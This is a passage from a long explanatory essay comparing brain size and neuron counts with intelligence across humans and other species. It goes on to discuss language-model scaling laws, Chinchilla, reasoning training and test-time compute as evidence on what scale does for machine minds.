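### What volume leaves out

Researchers can't count neurons on an MRI scan. Grey matter also contains supporting cells, fibres and blood vessels, and Cox and colleagues say it is unclear whether brain size is a direct guide to the number of neurons. If it is a poor guide, the number of neurons could matter a great deal to intelligence even though brain volume correlates only weakly with it. Pietschnig and colleagues therefore go further than their data allow when they infer from the weak correlation that the number of neurons is unlikely to explain why some people are more intelligent than others.

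Measures of the brain's wiring have improved predictions of *g* less than one might expect. Cox and colleagues combined the volumes of grey and white matter with measures of white-matter damage and of how water moves along nerve fibres, which reflects the fibres' condition. In people aged 63 or younger, the combination explained 5.4% of the variation in *g*, less than the 8.2% that total volume alone explained. In older people, it explained 13.6%, compared with 9.5% for total volume alone. The condition of the tissue may matter more in old age because some brains have by then deteriorated much more than others.

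Other findings suggest that connections matter. The thalamus, a small structure that exchanges signals with much of the cortex, correlated with *g* at about 0.25, almost as strongly as the whole brain. *Structural architecture and brain network efficiency link polygenic scores to intelligence* attributes part of genes' influence on intelligence to their effects on the surface area of the cortex and the efficiency of brain networks. *Genetic contribution to intrinsic functional connectivity underlying general intelligence* examined which parts of twins' brains tend to be active together. A model trained on these patterns in one twin could predict the other's general intelligence if the twins were identical, but not if they were fraternal. Genes therefore seem to shape the connections that matter for intelligence, though these results don't show how much connections matter compared with size.

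### Beyond the human range

A correlation depends partly on how much brains vary, and human brains don't vary much. In UK Biobank the average volume was 1,168 cubic centimetres, with a standard deviation of 111. If volumes follow a bell curve, about 95% of people have between 946 and 1,390 cubic centimetres, so the top of that range is only about 1.5 times the bottom. Suppose that brains varied *u* times as much and that each extra cubic centimetre had the same effect as now. The correlation would be

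$$\frac{ur}{\sqrt{1+r^2(u^2-1)}}$$

The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about 0.24 among humans, but it would rise to about 0.60 in a population where the standard deviation of brain size was three times as large. The weak correlation among humans is therefore compatible with a large benefit from a large increase in brain size.

Whether each extra cubic centimetre would keep having the same effect is another matter. In Nave and colleagues' data, 100 extra cubic centimetres of grey and white matter went with a score 0.17 standard deviations higher, or about 2.5 IQ points. If the relationship is a straight line, doubling an average brain would add about 30 points. But the benefit might shrink as brains grow. Let *s* be a brain's size as a multiple of the average. A straight line and a flattening curve with the same slope at the average are

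$$\text{IQ}=100+30(s-1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{IQ}=100+30\ln s$$

| Size compared with the average brain | Straight line | Flattening curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 times (smaller than about 97% of people) | 94.3 | 93.7 |
| 1.19 times (larger than about 97% of people) | 105.7 | 105.2 |
| 2 times | 130 | 121 |
| 10 times | 370 | 169 |

The predictions differ by about half an IQ point at the edges of the normal human range and by 200 points for a brain ten times the average size. An IQ of 370 has no real meaning, because IQ compares people with each other, but the gap shows how little we can learn from human data about much larger brains. Nave and colleagues' results suggest that the link weakens or disappears among people with very large brains. But it also seems to weaken among people with very small brains, where the flattening curve would be steepest, and few people are at either extreme.

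Human brains also share one basic design. A person with a large brain has slightly more of nearly every component, arranged in the usual way, and about the same number of years to learn. An engineer who had ten times the hardware for a digital mind could change the design to suit it and give the mind more to learn from, or could waste most of the hardware on a program that can't use it. Researchers have to turn to other species to compare brains that differ in size by factors of ten or a thousand.

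## Brain size and intelligence across species, and what scale does for machines

A human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's but only a fifth the size of a sperm whale's, according to a passage by Bostrom that AI Impacts reproduces. The chimpanzee comparison supports his argument that a moderate increase in brainpower can have enormous consequences, but the whale comparison is hard to reconcile with it, because sperm whales don't seem to be smarter than people. Biologists have tried to explain this mismatch by correcting brain size for body size and, more recently, by counting neurons.

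### Brain size relative to the body

A large body needs more brain tissue to sense and move it, so one way to correct for body size is to divide brain weight by body weight. This ratio favours small animals because brain weight rises less than proportionally with body weight across species. *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures* reports that the brain makes up 10% of a shrew's weight, 1.86% of a man's, 1.25% of a bottlenose dolphin's and 0.4% of a chimpanzee's.

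The encephalisation quotient, or EQ, allows for this by comparing an animal's brain with the brain of a typical mammal of the same weight. With both weights in grams,

$$\text{EQ}=\frac{\text{brain weight}}{0.12\times(\text{body weight})^{0.67}}$$

A typical 65-kilogram mammal would have a brain of about 200 grams, so a person of that weight with a 1,350-gram brain has an EQ of 6.7. A typical five-tonne mammal would have a brain of 3,700 grams, so an elephant of that weight with a 4,600-gram brain has an EQ of only about 1.2.

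EQ ranks humans first, but it is a poor guide to intelligence in other animals. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, note that the African elephant's EQ is close to a camel's or a squirrel's, which doesn't fit how elephants behave. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* gives the example of capuchin monkeys, which have higher EQs than gorillas but lower cognitive ability.

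The formula may also overcorrect for body size. *A farewell to EQ* compares males and females of the same primate species and gets an exponent of about 0.27 instead of 0.67. With the lower exponent, an animal twice as heavy needs a brain only 21% larger to get the same score, rather than 59% larger. In primates, body size accounts for more than 90% of the differences in brain size, according to *Whatever you want*, so a strong correction removes most of the differences researchers hoped to study.

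Robert Deaner and colleagues compared the two approaches in a 2007 study, which Sotala cites as evidence that bigger brains go with intelligence across species. They took estimates of each primate's general cognitive ability from an earlier analysis of published experiments and checked which brain measures predicted them. Absolute brain size predicted cognitive ability well, but EQ did not. Whole brain size was also as good a predictor as the size of the neocortex, the part biologists usually associate with thinking.

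Deaner told Grand Valley State University that correcting completely for body size is "almost certainly a mistake", but that some correction is probably necessary. If none were needed, men's larger brains should give them higher IQs than women, and elephants and whales should be smarter than people. His study left humans out, so it can't be used to estimate how much of humans' lead in intelligence comes from brain size.

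### One test for 36 species

Experiments on different species are hard to compare when each laboratory uses its own methods. *The Evolution of Self-Control* (MacLean, Hare and colleagues, 2014) reported tests of 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds on two tasks with standard procedures.

In the cylinder task, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The researchers then replaced the tube with a transparent one, and the animal had to go round to the end again instead of reaching straight for the visible food. Each animal had ten attempts. In the A-not-B task, the animal found food in the same container three times, then watched the researcher put food there and move it to another container. It had one chance to find the food.

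The table shows how much of the variation between species each brain measure explained. Single figures are for the combined score on both tasks, and ranges cover several scores.

| Brain measure | All species | Primates only |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute volume | 43% to 60% | 55% to 68% |
| EQ | 33% | 17% |
| Volume above or below that expected for body weight | 3% | 18% to 30% |

Absolute brain volume predicted the A-not-B results much less well, because the Asian elephant had the largest brain in the study and the lowest score. Without the elephant, the link was strong. MacLean and colleagues urge extreme caution about the elephant's result because the species did only one of the tasks, but excluding it also removes the best test of whether size matters beyond the primate range.

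Animals with big brains usually have big bodies, and across all species body weight alone predicted the combined scores almost as well as brain volume did. Brain volume was clearly the better predictor only among primates. Primates that eat a wider range of foods also scored higher, and in an analysis that included both diet and brain volume, diet had the larger effect.

The tests may not have been equally fair to every animal. MacLean and colleagues required all of them to pass the same training stage first, which rules out some problems, such as an animal not wanting the food. But monkeys may still find it easier than birds to follow three containers. A 2025 reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, reports that only monkeys and apes beat chance at A-not-B. However, the comparison included just three bird species and one rodent, too few to show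 that birds or rodents can't do the task.

Passing these tests may also require less than the word "self-control" suggests. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* distinguishes holding back a movement, which is all the cylinder requires, from giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. *The comparative science of “self-control”* argues that MacLean and colleagues' conclusion therefore gives no insight into how self-control evolved. Their study is good evidence about one simple skill in primates, but a claim about intelligence in general would need tests of planning, memory and learning.

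Evidence from birds further weakens the case that intelligence depends on brain size. *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) describes a self-control task on which birds with larger brains did better than other birds, but birds as a group did as well as primates with far larger brains. A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams, while a chimpanzee's weighs nearly 400.

### Counting neurons instead

Brains of the same weight can contain very different numbers of neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found a quick way to count them. She dissolves the brain into a liquid that preserves the cell nuclei, according to Scientific American's *Searching For The Elephant's Genius Inside the Largest Brain on Land*. Each cell has one nucleus, so counting the nuclei gives the number of cells, and a further stain shows which nuclei belong to neurons.

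In primates, a brain with twice as many neurons weighs about twice as much. In rodents, larger brains also have larger neurons, so weight rises much faster than the number of neurons. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human's would weigh more than 30 kilograms. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) therefore describes the human brain as an ordinary primate brain on a larger scale.

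Absolute brain size predicts intelligence well among primates, where it is a good guide to the number of neurons, but badly elsewhere. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's and has three times as many neurons, 257 billion compared with 86 billion. But Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found 97.5% of the elephant's neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. They suggest that the elephant needs so many there to control its trunk. Its cerebral cortex weighs twice as much as a human's but has a third as many neurons. The count comes from half the brain of one elephant, though an older estimate of 7 to 8 billion cortical neurons is similar.

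The table combines their figures with those from *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025) and with carnivore counts described in Science News Explores' *Dog wins tally of nerve cells in the outer wrinkles*.

| Animal | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|
| Human | 16.3 billion |
| Gorilla and orangutan | about 9 billion (estimated) |
| Chimpanzee | about 8 billion (estimated) |
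| African elephant | 5.6 billion |
| Northern minke whale | about 3 billion |
| Macaques and baboon | 1 to 3 billion |
| Lion | 0.5 billion |

This order looks far more plausible than one based on brain weight. In *The paradox of the elephant brain*, published in Nautilus, Herculano-Houzel suggests that elephants may have too few neurons in the front of the cortex for the kind of task that MacLean and colleagues gave them.

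Birds have no layered cortex like a mammal's, but a region called the pallium does similar work. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz, Kocourek et al., 2016) counted neurons in 28 bird species and found that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many as primates with brains of the same weight. Parrots and crows also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016), a macaw has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque, though its brain is the size of a walnut and the macaque's is the size of a lemon.

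The best evidence that these neurons matter comes from wild birds. Sol Rueda, Olkowicz and colleagues (2022), in *Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size*, combined neuron counts for 111 species with more than 4,400 published reports of birds eating a new food or finding food in a new way. Species with more neurons in the pallium innovated more, even after controlling for body size and shared ancestry. Neurons in the brainstem, which is less involved in thinking, predicted innovation less well. Innovative species had lower neuron densities on average, so denser packing didn't help in itself.

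The study also helps settle the argument over absolute versus relative brain size. The pallium makes up much of a bird's brain, so a species that evolves many extra neurons there has a brain that is large both in absolute terms and relative to its body. Either measure can therefore predict intelligence without causing it.

### Doubts about neuron counts

Whales may still break the pattern, because researchers disagree about how many neurons they have. The 2025 count found about a third as many cortical neurons in the minke whale as in a gorilla. By that count, large whales should fall between monkeys and great apes in ability. In 2007 Nina Eriksen and Bente Pakkenberg estimated 12.8 billion for the minke whale, about four times the 2025 figure. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated 37.2 billion for the long-finned pilot whale, over twice the human figure. If the higher estimates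 are right, neuron numbers explain whales' abilities no better than brain weight does.

A larger neuron count might also reflect a skill other than reasoning. A raccoon's brain is the size of a cat's but has about as many cortical neurons as a dog's, and raccoons are known as clever problem-solvers. But they also have very sensitive paws, and the biologist Sarah Benson-Amram warned that the extra neurons may process touch.

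If more neurons make a better mind, individuals with more neurons should also outperform others of their own species. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* reports that the evidence is mixed. Researchers found this effect in guppies bred for larger brains, but not in laboratory mice. They found a moderate effect in humans, using indirect measures of neuron number.

Neurons also differ between species. *Of mice and men* reports that one part of the cortex has about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre in humans and 137,600 in mice, but each human neuron has many more branches and may do more with its inputs. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* disputes the idea that the cortex is a general-purpose computer whose power depends on its number of neurons. On this view, a crow and an ape that pass the same test may have evolved different abilities suited to different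 bodies.

Neuron number is still the best single measure available, but it only roughly explains differences in intelligence between species. The difference between humans and other apes matters most for the comparison with machines.

### Whether size produced the human lead

Humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. Bostrom's inference from apes to much larger machines depends on what the extra neurons did. They might have made each person much better at solving problems, or they might have made people somewhat better at learning from each other, with thousands of generations of learning producing the rest of humans' advantage over chimpanzees.

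The historical record favours the second explanation. People in Africa had brains about as large as ours 300,000 years ago, but nobody farmed until roughly 12,000 years ago or wrote until about 5,000 years ago. So almost everything that separates a modern city from a chimpanzee group appeared after human brains had stopped growing.

Experiments with children support the same conclusion. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-olds, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On problems about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about 74% right and the apes about half that. A two-year-old's brain is already more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, but the extra tissue had not yet produced better physical reasoning. The comparison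 is imperfect, though, because two-year-olds are still developing and the testers were human.

In 2018, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues published the cultural brain hypothesis, a mathematical model of how culture and brain size might drive each other. In the model, a larger brain can hold more useful knowledge but uses more energy. Animals can discover knowledge themselves or learn it from others. When others know a lot, the benefit of a larger brain outweighs the extra energy it uses because there is more to learn, and the growing store of knowledge supports a larger population. Under a narrow range of conditions, including very accurate learning from others, larger brains and greater knowledge keep reinforcing each other.

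A simpler calculation shows why accuracy matters so much. Suppose that each generation passes on a fraction *s* of what it knows and discovers an amount *a* of its own. Knowledge then levels off at

$$\frac{a}{1-s}$$

If a group retains half of its knowledge each generation, it ends up with two generations' worth of discoveries, while a group that retains 95% ends up with twenty. The second group knows ten times as much, though its members are no better at discovering things. A modest change in the brain that improved teaching and language could therefore greatly increase what a group achieves.

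Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours but left much less evidence of art and complex tools than the modern humans who replaced them, so size alone evidently wasn't enough. Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups, which would have limited how much knowledge they could accumulate. But their brains also had a different shape, and some researchers think they devoted more tissue to vision and to controlling a heavier body, so we can't tell from this case whether culture or brain organisation explains the difference.

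*Homo naledi*, a human relative that lived in southern Africa around 300,000 years ago, had a brain of about 465 to 610 cubic centimetres, less than half the size of ours. In 2023 Lee Berger and colleagues claimed that it buried its dead, which many people had thought required a large brain, but other researchers dispute the evidence. *Homo floresiensis*, which had an even smaller brain, is a firmer example of what a small brain can do, since archaeologists have found its bones alongside stone tools on the Indonesian island of Flores.

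The brain still matters. In the 1930s and 1940s, American psychologists raised chimpanzees at home like children, but the chimpanzees never learned more than a few words and could not absorb the human culture around them. Most likely, changes in the brain, probably including its size, let our ancestors pass some threshold in learning from each other, and culture then produced most of our visible lead.

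If humans' lead over other species came mainly from passing on knowledge with few losses, the argument for larger machines is weaker. A language model learns from a great deal of what people have written, so it starts with much of the culture that took humans thousands of generations to build. Making it larger won't give it that benefit a second time. The human lead would then be better evidence for the value of sharing weights between copies than for the value of size.

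### What a larger network gains

Engineers can double the size of a neural network and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do with an ape's brain. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's error from its size and training. In language models, the error, or loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

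Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that loss falls smoothly as models grow. With plenty of data, ten times as many weights lowered it by about 16%. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. The first term is the error that would remain however large the model and its training text became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second is the cost of having too few weights, and the third is the cost of having too little text.

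| Weights | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.89 | 15.1% |
| Unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 1.85 | 15.7% |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 16.3% |

Adding weights alone improves a model slightly, but the improvement soon levels off. By this formula, even a model of unlimited size trained on the same text would do worse than one with ten times the weights and ten times the text. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2024 and got different constants, which make the last two rows nearly equal but leave them in the same order.

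Hoffmann and colleagues tested this lesson by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, had four times as many weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, so the two took similar amounts of computing to train. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the knowledge test MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher. The smaller network was better because it had learned from more text. A person with an unusually large brain is like Gopher, with more capacity than average but no extra years to learn.

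Small improvements in loss can still matter a great deal in long tasks, where mistakes accumulate. But the formula only predicts how well a model guesses the next token, and it is much harder to predict what useful abilities will result.

### Getting more from the same size

Models have also improved a great deal without growing. DeepSeek's R1-Zero became much better at competition mathematics through training in reasoning, with no change in its number of weights. The 2025 paper that reported this also compared two ways of training a 32-billion-weight model. The model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, after practising on problems by itself, and 72.6% when it learned instead from about 800,000 examples, most of them written by the much larger R1.

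OpenAI's results from early 2025 show what size and reasoning training each contribute. GPT-4.5 was the company's largest model at the time. The much cheaper o3-mini had learned to write a long chain of thought before answering.

| Model | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 87.3% |

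GPT-4.5 knew far more facts than the others and was much better at mathematics than GPT-4o, so scale helped with both. But o3-mini easily beat GPT-4.5 at mathematics despite knowing the fewest facts. The models differed in more than size and reasoning, and OpenAI hasn't published how many weights they have, so we can't use the table to calculate the exact effect of either.

In September 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released that August, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was more capable. OpenAI doesn't publish these figures, so Epoch had to infer them. Epoch's explanation was that expanding reasoning training, which had started from a small budget, was a cheaper way to improve than building another huge model. It expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6, because reasoning training can't keep growing that fast without becoming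 a major expense itself.

Using more computation to answer a question can also partly make up for a model's smaller size. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues gave a small model extra computation to search for and revise its answers. On problems it already solved some of the time, it could beat a model 14 times larger when both used the same total computation. On the hardest problems, using that computation for a larger model worked better. Tran and Kiela's single agents also did better in 2026 when they had more tokens for reasoning.

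In 2021, Andy Jones measured how much extra computing in training can replace computing during play, using programs that play the board game Hex. A program given ten times as much computing in training needed only about a fifteenth as much during play to reach the same strength. Hex has simple rules and a clear winner, so the ratio could be very different for other tasks. All these experiments support Sotala's expectation that more hardware makes a better mind, but the hardware often helps more when it is used for extra practice or longer thought than when it is used for a larger network.
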